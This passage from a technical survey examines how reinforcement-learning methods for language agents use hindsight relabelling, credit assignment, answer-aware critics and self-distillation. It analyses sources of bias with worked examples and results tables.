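The bias arises because the trainers choose the label by looking at the outcome. If they labelled all 1,000 gambles G no matter where they ended, the records would show 100 successes and 900 failures, which is the correct rate. But most records would then be failures again, the problem relabelling was meant to solve. Blier and Ollivier's algorithm credits the goal that the agent has just reached, but learns about later rewards using goals drawn independently of the attempt. This removes the bias but makes the updates noisier. *USHER* (2022) keeps the hindsight labels and corrects the bias by importance sampling, which reweights the records to undo the effect of how the trainers selected them. It reports higher success rates in a range of environments with randomness.

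### Writing a new task for a language agent

The goal of a language agent is a written request, so relabelling requires someone to write a new one. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) assigns this to language models. The method starts with failed attempts at using websites and other tools, and processes each one as follows:

1. A detector classifies the failure and discards attempts with serious reasoning errors or no useful results.
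2. An extractor lists what the agent actually found or did.
3. A relabeller, GPT-4o-mini, reads this list and writes a request that the attempt would fully satisfy. It also sees the original request, but only as a guide to style and difficulty.
4. A verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the new request and the whole attempt, and accepts the pair only if the attempt supports every claim in the request.

If either model's confidence is too low, the relabeller tries again, for up to three attempts in total. The models come from different companies, so they are less likely to make the same errors than two runs of one model. However, if no version passes, the published procedure can use one that the relabeller rated slightly below the threshold, without the verifier checking it.

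Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, and tested on 200 other WebArena tasks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave these results:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original tasks | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Relabelling with random tasks | 20.4% |
| Relabelling without the verifier | 25.7% |
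| Full method | 26.5% |

Relabelling clearly helped on tasks that the relabeller had not written. But even random tasks worked better than successes alone, so some of the gain may come from extra practice with web pages and commands rather than from accurate labels. The verifier added less than a point, though it reduced the share of pairs that three human raters judged invalid from 5.9% to 2.9%.

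These raters checked whether each attempt was a correct and complete demonstration of its new task. They did not judge whether a user would make such a request or how hard the task was, and they could not tell whether the agent had succeeded by luck. For example, an agent might pick one of ten similar products without checking which one the user wants. The relabeller can then write a request for that exact product, and training will reinforce picking without checking.

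One of Ding's printed examples casts doubt on the labels too. The agent was originally asked which of a project's open issues on GitLab, a site for managing software, had gone 30 days without an update. It found 11 open issues, filtered them down to the 8 with recent updates, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found." The report was wrong, since the other three were stale by those numbers. The new task asks for all open issues with their labels and dates. Both models accepted the pairing because the agent had loaded a page with all 11 issues, even though its report mentions only 8. A policy trained on this pair would learn to leave issues out.

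### Details that no user would know

In that example, and in a second one about restaurants, the relabeller made the task easier by dropping the requirement that the agent had failed to meet. A relabeller can also make a task easier by putting too much detail in the new one. Suppose the original request was "The export drops the last row of my table. Please fix it." The agent never finds the cause, but along the way it corrects a date format in line 212 of `parser.py`. A relabeller might write, "In `parser.py`, change the date format in line 212 to day-month-year."

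The attempt satisfies this request, which looks about as complex as the original. But a user would more likely write, "My dates come out in the wrong order." The agent would then have to find the file, the line and the cause, which is most of the work. The relabelled task states all three, so a policy can learn to make the edit without learning to work out which edit is needed. In the earlier sections, knowledge of the answer affected the reward or the solution to imitate. Here it is part of the policy's input during training, but real requests won't include it.

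A verifier that checks only whether the attempt supports the new request would accept one containing details the agent discovered during the attempt. It may favour such requests, since exact names and numbers are easy to confirm. Ding instructs the relabeller to write a natural request that matches the original's difficulty, but the verifier's instructions don't mention naturalness or difficulty. A simple check would be to count how many of the names and numbers in the new request first appeared partway through the attempt. A high proportion would suggest that the request contains the agent's discoveries. Neither of Ding's printed examples has this fault, and the gains on held-out tasks suggest that most of the data doesn't either.

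### Running the new task again

In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025), a model summarizes a failed attempt and writes a task to fit it. As a safeguard, the agent then has to attempt the new task from the beginning, and a grader scores the new attempt. About half of the failed attempts lead to a success this way. The system turns successes and failures into written advice, stored in a knowledge base that the agent consults on later tasks, rather than training the agent's parameters.

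Running the task again removes much of the bias from luck. If 100 lucky gambles are labelled G and the agent gambles again each time, only about 10 of the new attempts succeed. The records then show the true 10% success rate, because the new results don't affect which label is chosen.

But a second run doesn't show whether the task gives too much away. An agent that reads "line 212 of `parser.py`" is more likely to succeed than one that has to find the line, so keeping only the tasks that agents pass would favour those that give away the most. The new task also needs a new grader. If whoever writes it also works from the failed attempt, the grader can have the same faults as other checks written from a single solution.

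Relabelling improved BREW's results on all three of its benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Without relabelling | With relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks, o3 as planner) | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 46.8% | 48.5% |

Each knowledge base came from only 20 or 30 training tasks, and building it with relabelling took about 40% more model calls. A fairer comparison would give the version without relabelling the same number of extra attempts at the original tasks.

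### Hindsight credit assignment

Trainers can also use the outcome to decide which actions deserve credit, without changing the task. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2019, called hindsight credit assignment. It compares how likely an action is among attempts that had a certain outcome with how likely it is in general:

ratio = h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

Here a is the action, s is the state in which the agent took it, π is the policy's ordinary probability, and h is the probability of the action once the outcome is known. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals

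P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s)

so it is above 1 if the action makes the outcome more likely and below 1 if it makes the outcome less likely.

Suppose the agent chooses the gamble and the steady route equally often. Out of 100 attempts, about 5 gambles and 30 steady attempts reach G, or 35% overall.

| Action | Ordinary probability | Probability given G | Ratio | Ratio × 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
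| Gamble | 0.50 | 5/35 = 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Steady route | 0.50 | 30/35 = 0.86 | 1.71 | 0.60 |

Multiplying each ratio by the overall success rate gives the true success rates of the two actions. The calculation uses the outcome, but luck does not distort it, because few of the attempts that reached G were gambles.

Hindsight credit assignment depends on describing the outcome well enough. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) tested this in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* with a 100-step task in which the first action leads to one of two branches. On the "skill" branch, the last action determines the reward. On the "luck" branch, the reward depends on a coin flip. Both branches end with the same observation, so the first action can't be inferred from how an attempt ended. Hindsight credit assignment failed to learn the task, as they had predicted.

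### Asking a language model for the hindsight probability

The original method trains a separate model to estimate h, which is difficult when an action can be any piece of text. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces that model with a prompt. In this method, called HCAPO, the policy itself reads a prompt that includes the successful outcome and computes how probable each of its earlier actions would be. The policy only has to score existing actions, which takes about 8% of training time.

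HCAPO divides each action's score by the average score of all actions in the same attempt and limits this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. It multiplies the ratio by the attempt's reward, discounted by the number of remaining steps, then normalizes the product across the group and adds it to the usual GRPO advantage. It also removes negative hindsight signals from successful attempts.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, HCAPO achieved a 91.4% success rate on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, an online shopping simulation, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 73.8%, and agents needed about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8.

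The hindsight ratio may not account for all of this. The added term discounts rewards by 5% per remaining step, so it favours short attempts even if every ratio is 1, whereas the GRPO part has no discount. Tan and colleagues varied the weight of the whole term, which does not separate the effect of the ratio from that of the discount. Fixing every ratio at 1 while keeping the discount would separate them. They also cite a fall in "redundant" actions, those with low hindsight scores, as evidence that the scores are accurate. But training rewards high scores, so low-scoring actions could become rarer even if the scores were inaccurate.

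### What the prompt loses

In the theory, the correct denominator for the ratio is the ordinary probability of the same action in the same state, but HCAPO substitutes an average of hindsight probabilities. Tan and colleagues justify this by noting that the ordinary probability equals the average of the hindsight probabilities over all possible outcomes. HCAPO, however, averages over different actions, in different states, under one outcome.

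A hypothetical two-step attempt illustrates the effect, with one routine action and one decisive action, each a single token. HCAPO takes the fifth root of each probability, which makes the differences smaller, then divides by the average.

| Action | Ordinary probability | Probability given success | Correct ratio | HCAPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.09 |
| Decisive | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 0.91 |

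The routine action gets the higher ratio because it is predictable, even though it did nothing to make success more likely. The decisive action may still get some credit, since HCAPO also compares successful attempts with failures.

HCAPO also multiplies the ratio by the wrong reward. The theory uses the average reward over all attempts from that state, which is 0.35 in the gambling example. HCAPO uses the reward of an attempt that took the action, which already reflects the action's effect. Even with correct ratios, this would value the gamble at 0.03 and the steady route at 1.03, instead of 0.10 and 0.60. Limiting the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2 prevents most of the distortion, giving values of 0.08 and 0.72.

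The numerator has a different problem. The correct h is the share of successful attempts that took the action. A model told that an attempt succeeded may instead justify each action, much as models do when they write solutions toward a known answer. If it is told that the agent reached G, it might give the gamble a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.14. The ratio would then be 1 and the gamble's estimated value 0.35, more than three times its real success rate, which would bring back the bias toward lucky actions.

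Tan and colleagues report a related failure on ALFWorld. The prompted model rated the final "clean object" action as useful but sometimes gave low scores to necessary earlier steps, such as walking to the object or opening a container. This suggests the scores partly reflect how closely an action resembles the stated outcome. Averaging each step's value with that of the next step raised the success rate from 91.4% to 96.9%.

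Trainers could test the prompted probabilities by also asking for them after a failure. The probabilities after success and after failure, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, must average to the ordinary probability. In the example, the gamble's correct probabilities are 0.14 after success and 0.69 after failure, and 0.35 × 0.14 + 0.65 × 0.69 ≈ 0.5. A model would fail this test if its probability for the gamble rose above 0.5 after success and stayed at 0.5 after failure.

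### Separating luck from the action

Counterfactual credit assignment, which Mesnard and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses later events to estimate how lucky an attempt was. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method summarizes the rest of the attempt in a set of features, Φ, and gives the action the credit

G − E[G | s, Φ]

where G is the total reward that followed the action. The second term is the reward to expect from that state given the same luck. The features should predict the reward as well as possible, but given the state, they must carry no information about which action the agent took.

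Li and colleagues' coin-flip example shows why Φ must be independent of the action. The agent chooses X = 0 or X = 1, a fair coin gives U = 0 or U = 1, and the reward is 100U + X. Choosing 1 always earns 1 point more than choosing 0 for the same coin result, but the coin's much larger effect on the reward makes this hard to see. If Φ contains only the coin flip and the agent chooses each action half the time, the expected reward is 100U + 0.5. Subtracting this from the actual reward gives a credit of +0.5 for choosing 1 and −0.5 for choosing 0, with no noise from the coin. If Φ also reveals the action, the expected reward equals the actual reward and both choices get zero credit. The same condition matters for critics that see the answer.

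The condition is hard to meet with language agents because later text usually reveals earlier actions. For example, the agent's final message is unsuitable as a feature because it often describes what the agent did. A website failure that would have happened anyway is a suitable feature.

Li and colleagues replace such features with a simulation. They run the attempt again with some actions changed, reusing the original random events wherever the state and action still match, and compare the rewards. On the skill-and-luck task, several older methods did as well as the simulation or better when the rewards had no added noise, but the simulation did best when noise was added. The simulation requires an environment the trainers can reset, which is easy for a mathematics problem but seldom possible for an agent working on live websites.

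## Critics that see the answer

When trainers use a critic, the advantage is a rollout's final reward minus the critic's prediction. As with the luck estimate in counterfactual credit assignment, the prediction must not depend on the action it helps evaluate. If that condition is met, the critic can have the gold answer in its input without changing the average update. This guarantee fails if the critic's output becomes the reward, or if the policy learns from text the critic wrote.

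### Why subtracting a prediction is harmless

Suppose a rollout on the counting problem has found 16, 11 and 5 and written "16 + 11". The next token is "−" or "+", each with probability 0.5. "−" leads to 22 and a reward of 1, while "+" leads to 32 and a reward of 0.

A language model gives each possible token a score called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. With two tokens at 0.5, raising the logit of "−" changes the log-probability of "−" at a rate of +0.5 and that of "+" at a rate of −0.5. The update to the logit is this rate times the advantage. If the critic always predicts b, the average update is

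0.5 × (1 − b) × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0 − b) × (−0.5) = 0.25

The prediction b cancels out of the average update, so even an absurd value doesn't change that average, but it can make individual updates noisier. With b = 0.5, the update is 0.25 whichever token the policy writes. With b = 10, the update is −4.5 for one token and +5 for the other, so training needs many rollouts to recover the average of 0.25.

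The result changes if the critic has seen which token the policy chose:

| What the critic has seen | Prediction if "−" | Prediction if "+" | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing after "16 + 11" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Part of what follows | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| The final result | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the critic is always right, so the advantage is always zero and the policy learns nothing.

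The general proof takes two lines. Let h be the history (the problem and the text so far), y the next token, and z the critic's extra information. The prediction V(h, z) contributes this to the average update, apart from a minus sign:

E[V(h, z) ∇ log π(y | h)] = Σ P(z | h) V(h, z) × Σ π(y | h) ∇ log π(y | h)

The first sum runs over z and the second over y. The second sum equals the gradient of Σ π(y | h), which is zero because probabilities add up to 1. Splitting the expectation into two sums requires z and y to be independent given h. Venkatraman and colleagues call extra information admissible when it meets this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

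### Which inputs pass the test

The policy samples each token using only the history. Given that history, the token is therefore independent of anything fixed before it was sampled, however much that reveals about the correct answer.

| Extra input | Passes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer, reference solution or fixed rubric | Yes | It was fixed before the rollout began |
| Other rollouts on the problem, with their rewards | Yes | The policy sampled them independently |
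| Later tokens of the same rollout | No | They depend on the current token |
| The rollout's own final reward | No | It depends on the current token |
| Test results or other feedback on the rollout | Only for tokens after the feedback | Earlier tokens influenced it |

By this test, the hindsight prompt in HCAPO, which states that the attempt succeeded, could not serve as input to an unbiased critic.

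GRPO's group average mildly violates the rule that a baseline must not depend on the rollout whose reward it is subtracted from, because the average includes that reward. In the group where two of eight rollouts reached 22, a correct rollout gets an advantage of 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 before any division by the standard deviation. Leaving out its own reward gives 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86. Including the reward multiplies every advantage in the group by 7/8, so it changes the size of the update but not its direction.

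Information can also leak through the critic's parameters. If the critic trains on a rollout before scoring it, its prediction may reflect the reward that rollout earned. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore score every rollout before adding it to the critic's training data. In TETHER, they mix the critic's prediction with the average reward of the other rollouts, giving the critic more weight as its predictions improve. For the same reason, they set the weight for each batch using only earlier batches.

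### Less noise in the update

The gold answer helps a critic predict the reward. In the counting problem, a critic given the correct answer, 22, can predict from "16 + 11 + 5 = 32" that the rollout will probably fail. It lowers its predicted reward at that point, so the tokens after the mistake get an advantage near zero instead of a penalty for an error they didn't cause.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared GRPO's group average, an ordinary critic, and a critic with extra information, which they call a privileged value function. The two critics had the same training settings and computing resources.

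| Task | Extra input | Effect on training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym (generated puzzles), one rollout per problem | Correct answer | The ordinary critic levelled off earlier |
| Reasoning Gym, eight rollouts per problem | Correct answer | Small gain over the ordinary critic; both beat the group average |
| CodeIO (predicting a program's output or input) | The other three rollouts and their rewards | The ordinary critic fell slightly below the group average; the informed one beat both |
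| Sudoku, one cell per turn | Solved grid | Largest gain |

They also measured explained variance, 1 − Var(R − V)/Var(R), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic no better than a constant. The informed critic explained more variance on every task, with the largest improvement on Sudoku and the smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight rollouts. The gains in reward followed the same order. On Sudoku, a critic without the solved grid has to work out much of the puzzle to tell whether a partly filled grid can still be completed.

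The CodeIO result is especially relevant to avoiding leaks because the critic improved without a gold answer in its input. Other rollouts are available whenever the policy attempts a problem more than once.

These rewards were measured during training, with two or three runs per setting. They show that the policy learned the training tasks faster, but not how well it would do on new ones. The comparison with the group average is also uneven because the critics needed extra hardware (six machines instead of four for Sudoku).

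### When predictions replace observed rewards

The results above depend on subtracting the critic's prediction from the observed reward. Many trainers instead use generalized advantage estimation, which adds up changes in the critic's predictions. If the only reward comes at the end, the change at token t is

δ_t = V_{t+1} − V_t

except at the last token, where the observed reward R takes the place of V_{t+1}. The advantage is

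A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave R − V_t, as before. At λ = 0, only V_{t+1} − V_t remains, so a token earns credit for raising the critic's prediction. V_{t+1} is computed from text that includes the token, so the proof does not cover this term. This reward has the same form as the rewards for raising an answer probe's confidence.

With a perfect critic, the average advantage would still be right because V_{t+1} would equal the true expected reward, but an imperfect critic that has the answer can reward text that doesn't improve the chance of success. Suppose the correct answer is 22 and the policy, which has a 25% chance of success, writes "17, 22, 27 or 32", which does not change that chance. A critic with the answer in its input raises its prediction from 0.25 to 0.60 because the list contains 22. At λ = 0, the list gets an advantage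 of 0.35. At λ = 1, it gets 0.75 in the quarter of rollouts that succeed and −0.25 in the rest, which averages to zero.

Values of λ in between let in part of the error. If we treat the list as one step, and the prediction stays at 0.60 for 1,000 tokens before returning to 0.25, the list's average credit is 0.35 × (1 − λ¹⁰⁰⁰). That is almost the full 0.35 at λ = 0.99, but only about 0.04 at λ = 0.999888.

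Venkatraman and colleagues tried that last value on Reasoning Gym. With rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens, about 40% of the final reward's weight reaches the first token. Both kinds of critic earned clearly higher training rewards than at λ = 1, so accepting a little bias to reduce noise can be worthwhile. The team kept λ = 1 in its main experiments so that the guarantee would apply.

### Critics in robotics and partly hidden environments

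Robotics researchers used informed critics well before developers applied them to language models. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained robot arms in a simulator. The critic received the exact positions and velocities of the robot and a block, while the policy received only camera images. This sped up learning, and the policies worked on a real arm without real-world training data.

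Their method changes the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises the critic's score, rather than subtracting that score from another quantity, so errors in the critic can affect what the policy learns. This was less risky in their tasks because the camera showed almost the whole scene. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, object that the experiments therefore provide little evidence about environments where important facts are hidden from the policy.

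A critic can go wrong when it knows the state of the world but not what the policy has observed. One of Baisero and Amato's test tasks has a good exit and a bad one, and the colour of a beacon shows which is which. Suppose an agent that has seen the beacon always chooses correctly, and one that hasn't chooses correctly half the time. At the fork between the exits, the state of the world is the same for both agents. If the two cases are equally common, a critic that sees only the state predicts a success rate of 0.75 for both, instead of 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

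The 0.75 would only add noise if it were used as a baseline at λ = 1, because the state is settled before the agent acts. But the error matters in the version Baisero and Amato analyze, which uses changes in the prediction. Going to look at the beacon doesn't raise the prediction at the fork, so the agent gets too little credit for a step it needs. They also prove that a single value for each state is often not well defined, because the histories that could lead to a state depend on how long the agent has been acting. Their remedy is to give the critic both the state and the agent's history. Critics for language models usually meet this requirement already, because they read the answer and all the text so far.

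Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, extend the result from the full state to any signal that depends on it. They prove that if Q(h, i, a) is the true expected reward of action a given history h and signal i, then averaging over the signal gives

E[Q(h, i, a) | h] = Q(h, a)

so the policy update is the same on average with or without the signal. The signal can even be the action an all-knowing expert would take. The critic can use that action to predict rewards without the policy having to imitate it. As with λ below 1, the guarantee requires the values to be correct, and a trained critic only approximates them.

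Giving a critic more information doesn't always help. On 12 benchmark tasks, critics with selected signals often matched or beat critics with the full state, although on one task the ordinary critic did best. In an artificial environment where two of five state features determined nearly all of the reward, adding an irrelevant third feature to the agent's own two observations barely helped. Ebi and colleagues propose testing candidate signals by training one critic with the signal and one without, then comparing how well they predict rewards on held-out episodes. Developers could use the same test to find out whether a gold answer or a full reference solution helps a critic enough to justify including it.

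### Faster learning and earlier overfitting

Even an unbiased update can make a model worse on new problems. The update is unbiased with respect to the reward on the training problems, and a policy can raise that reward by learning to count or by memorizing that the answer to a particular question is 22. Reducing the noise in the update speeds up both the learning and the memorizing.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found signs of this in a deliberately small test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, using 1,024 rollouts in each of 1,500 rounds, or about 1,050 attempts per problem. Giving the critic the reference answer made the training reward rise faster and more steadily, and raised explained variance. Accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data, also rose faster but peaked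 earlier and then declined.

The earlier peak could occur even if the answer itself did no harm, because the informed critic may only have moved the policy faster along the same path. In that case, the policy would overfit sooner, and trainers could stop earlier with the same result. Plotting AIME accuracy against training reward instead of training time would help separate the two explanations. If the curves with and without the answer coincided, the two runs would differ only in speed, while a lower curve for the informed critic would point to additional damage.

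Qi and colleagues used λ = 0.99 for the policy's advantages, so the experiment also didn't test a purely unbiased signal. In a later test where the critic didn't see the answer, the policy again learned quickly and then declined on AIME with this setting, while with λ = 1 it learned more slowly and didn't decline. Some of the overfitting may therefore come from relying on the critic's predictions. Repeating the comparison with λ = 1 would show how much remains.

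With more varied data, the reference answer helped on both measures. On about 40,300 problems, it led to faster training, higher explained variance and better AIME 2025 accuracy. Worked solutions gave a modest improvement too, although only about 7,300 of the problems had one. These runs adjusted λ to the length of each response:

λ = 1 − 1/(α × length)

At α = 0.4, the value that worked best in the small test, only about 8% of the final reward's weight reaches the first token, regardless of length. The critic's own predictions therefore had considerable influence, yet held-out accuracy improved. The amount of repetition probably matters more here than strict unbiasedness. In the Sudoku experiment by Venkatraman and colleagues, the policy made only about eight attempts per puzzle, so it had much less opportunity to memorize.

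Qi and colleagues also reduced overfitting in the small test by leaving out a step common in many implementations, which divide all advantages in a batch by their standard deviation. As the policy masters its problems and the critic learns to predict its success, the advantages shrink, which should slow training automatically. Dividing by the shrinking standard deviation keeps the updates large and amplifies the remainder, which is mostly noise. Without this division, the model reached a similar training reward and did better on AIME.

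In a third experiment, a grading model scored open-ended responses against rubrics. Showing the rubric to the critic raised explained variance but did not improve the results, perhaps because the task was easy. Such a critic also can't fix a bad rubric. If the rubric rewards the exact phrase "ligament laxity", an unbiased critic preserves that reward on average and may help the policy learn to use the phrase sooner.

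### Critics whose scores become the reward

Some methods use the critic's judgment as the reward itself. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to write Python functions together with a simulated user. The agent starts with a vague request and can ask the user about details, such as how to treat unusual inputs. The user answers from reference code that the agent can't see, and ten hidden tests check the finished function.

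Their critic, which does have the reference code, learns from pairs of past rollouts on the same task, one more successful than the other. It scores each of the agent's turns by

A = (1/L) Σ log [π_critic(token | history, reference) / π_start(token | history, reference)]

where L is the number of tokens in the turn and π_start is the model before training. The critic learns to give the better rollout the higher total. To train the policy, Zhou and colleagues sample 16 possible replies for each turn, rank them by this score, and make a reply from the top half more likely relative to one from the bottom half. The outcome of the new replies plays no part, so the critic's errors become the policy's goals.

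In an ablation, Zhou and colleagues removed the division by L, and the policy wrote shorter and shorter replies until only 3.6% of its functions passed all the tests. If trainers had subtracted the critic's output from an observed reward, badly scaled scores would have added noise.

With the division, the reference code was a clear benefit on 1,000 test tasks, where the agent again had no access to it:

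| Training | Functions passing all tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Preferences between whole rollouts, no critic | 34.4% |
| Critic without the reference code | 31.2% |
| Critic with the reference code | 40.4% |

Using the critic gave worse results than using no critic, unless the critic had the reference answer. This is good evidence that scoring by a critic that sees the answer can teach a model a useful skill, though it isn't guaranteed to.

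Ranking can still distort what the policy learns, even if every score is correct. Suppose the agent can either guess a hidden requirement or ask about it, and these are its chances of success:

| Reply | Guess is right (60% of tasks) | Guess is wrong (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Ask | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Asking is much better on average, but a critic given the reference code ranks guessing first in the 60% of tasks where the guess is right. A policy trained on these rankings would learn to guess. Ebi and colleagues proved an identity that averages values over the hidden information, but rankings discard the sizes of those values. The large improvement on test tasks suggests that this was not the main effect in *SWEET-RL*, but counting how often the trained agent asks questions would help check.

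### Judging each search after the fact

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, apply a similar idea to agents that answer questions by searching. After each rollout, a language model reads the question, the gold answer and every turn, and labels each search "Good" or "Bad". A Good turn gets 1 and a Bad turn 0, and the method divides each mark by the number of Good turns in the rollout. The final advantage is

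0.25 × turn score + 0.75 × GRPO advantage

This critic fails the independence test because it reads what happened after each search. The method also adds the critic's output to the advantage instead of subtracting it. When all five rollouts in a group fail in the same way, the GRPO part is zero and the policy learns only from the critic's labels. A single Good search then gets +0.25, while four Good searches get about +0.06 each.

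Those labels could reward a lucky guess. Suppose the question asks where a film's director was born, and the answer is Lyon. An agent that searches for "directors born in Lyon" before identifying the director has assumed the answer. A critic that has "Lyon" in its prompt may label the search Good because the results contain the right city.

Zhang and colleagues tested the critic with and without the gold answer, using 7-billion-parameter models:

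| Critic | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 40.0% | 18.7% | 40.8% | 35.3% |
| Without the gold answer | 44.9% | 40.7% | 19.2% | 41.6% | 36.6% |
| With the gold answer | 44.2% | 42.8% | 19.4% | 47.2% | 38.4% |

The gold answer appears to add 1.8 points, but most of this comes from Bamboogle. The average gain on the other three benchmarks is 0.5 points. The Bamboogle score also fell back to 40.8% when a larger, more accurate critic with the same information replaced the first, so scores on that benchmark seem too noisy to show whether the answer helps. It is safer to conclude that reading the complete rollout helps somewhat even without the answer.

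Another way to judge the labels is to compare them with human ratings. On 20 rollouts, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human raters about 80% of the time, and removing the gold answer from the critics' input lowered agreement moderately. But these raters could approve of a search that looks sensible and contributes nothing. The survey by Zhang treats such judges as proxies until they are checked against actual continuations. For a search agent, that check would involve letting the policy finish the task many times from just before and just after a search, then comparing the two success rates.

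### Critiques that state the answer

A critic can also write its judgment in words. In *HindSearch* (2026), a judge reads a failed search rollout and the correct answer, then writes what the agent should have done differently. The method is a form of teaching because it turns this advice into a training target for every token. Agents trained this way averaged 39.4% on seven question-answering benchmarks.

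Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, show the critique to the policy itself. In their method, Critique-GRPO, the policy first attempts a problem several times. If every attempt fails, it receives a critique of each one and writes a revised solution. Training then uses both the attempts and some of the revisions, preferably correct ones, and removes the critique from the prompt. They compared three kinds of critique:

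- The first says only that the solution is incorrect.
- The second adds the answer, as in "the ground truth is 7/25".
- The third goes through the solution step by step and looks for errors. GPT-4o wrote these in the main experiments, from the problem and the attempt alone.

The second kind amounts to rationalization inside reinforcement learning. The baseline proof offers no protection, because the answer has influenced the tokens themselves.

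To compare the critiques, Zhang and colleagues took problems that a trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all four attempts. They then trained new models with each kind:

| Critique | Failed problems repaired | Final average, Qwen2.5-7B | Final average, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | – | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| "Incorrect", with the answer | 6.9% | 45.3% | 66.3% |
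| Step by step | 55.4% | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Stating the answer did not help the model repair more problems, and the final scores rose by only 0.7 and 0.3 points. This is surprising, since a model that copied 7/25 into its revision should pass a check of the final answer nearly every time. The model evidently made little use of the number, which limited both the benefit and the possible harm. A model that follows its prompt more closely could copy the answer far more often.

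The step-by-step critiques worked best, and they contained no supplied answer. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% with critiques it wrote itself, so GPT-4o's greater ability may not be the explanation. Pointing out where a solution went wrong can help the policy with other problems, whereas the answer 7/25 applies only to this one.

The method could make copied answers more harmful because it gives extra weight to tokens in a revision to which the policy would otherwise assign low probability. This weighting is meant to help the policy learn more from unfamiliar solutions, but it would also apply to a sudden "so the answer must be 7/25". Zhang and colleagues could check for such copying by measuring how early the answer first appears in revisions written with each kind of critique, as Lee and colleagues did for rationalized solutions.

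## Teachers that see the solution and score every token

In on-policy self-distillation, the policy learns from a copy of itself, called the self-teacher, that has the solution in its prompt. The policy attempts a problem, and the self-teacher assigns its own probabilities to every token of the attempt. Training then moves the policy's probabilities toward the self-teacher's. Because the policy imitates these probabilities, which it doesn't do with a critic's predictions, the self-teacher's knowledge of the answer can affect what the policy learns at every token.

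### How the method works

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced a version called OPSD (On-Policy Self-Distillation), in which the self-teacher reads a reference solution. On the counting problem, one update works like this:

1. The policy reads the problem and writes an attempt. Suppose it has got as far as "16 + 11".
2. The self-teacher reads the problem, the reference solution 16 + 11 − 5 = 22, and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The policy's attempt follows, as if the self-teacher had written it.
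3. Both models give a probability to every possible next token. The policy might give 0.8 to "=" and 0.2 to "−", while the self-teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9.
4. Training raises the policy's logit for "−" in proportion to the difference, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and lowers the logit for "=" by the same amount.

The self-teacher never generates text, so it can score all positions at once. If P_T stands for its probabilities and P_S for the policy's, the loss at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

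Σ P_T(v) log [P_T(v) / P_S(v)], summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

and the method averages this over the attempt. The policy gets a signal at every token even if all of its attempts at a problem fail, which is when GRPO provides none.

Zhao and colleagues used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, whereas GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. They report these averages over three sets of competition problems:

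| Model | Before training | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD, best checkpoint | OPSD after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 43.4% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% | 63.4% |

The smallest model clearly gained. For the other two, OPSD's advantage depends on picking its best checkpoint by test score. OPSD also saves proportionally less time than tokens. Robert and Qader cite a measurement in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2 seconds under equal budgets.

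The self-teacher's predictions differed from the policy's more on stylistic words, such as connectives, than on mathematical ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore capped how much any one vocabulary entry can add to the loss. Without the cap, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell during training. They also froze the self-teacher's parameters at their initial values.

### Feedback instead of a reference solution

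*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) proposed a related method, SDPO, which needs no written solutions. Its self-teacher receives feedback on the attempt, such as an error message or a failed test, along with a successful attempt at the same problem if there is one. In one example, the policy writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the self-teacher scores the same code, its probabilities differ from the policy's mainly on the tokens that set the end of the range.

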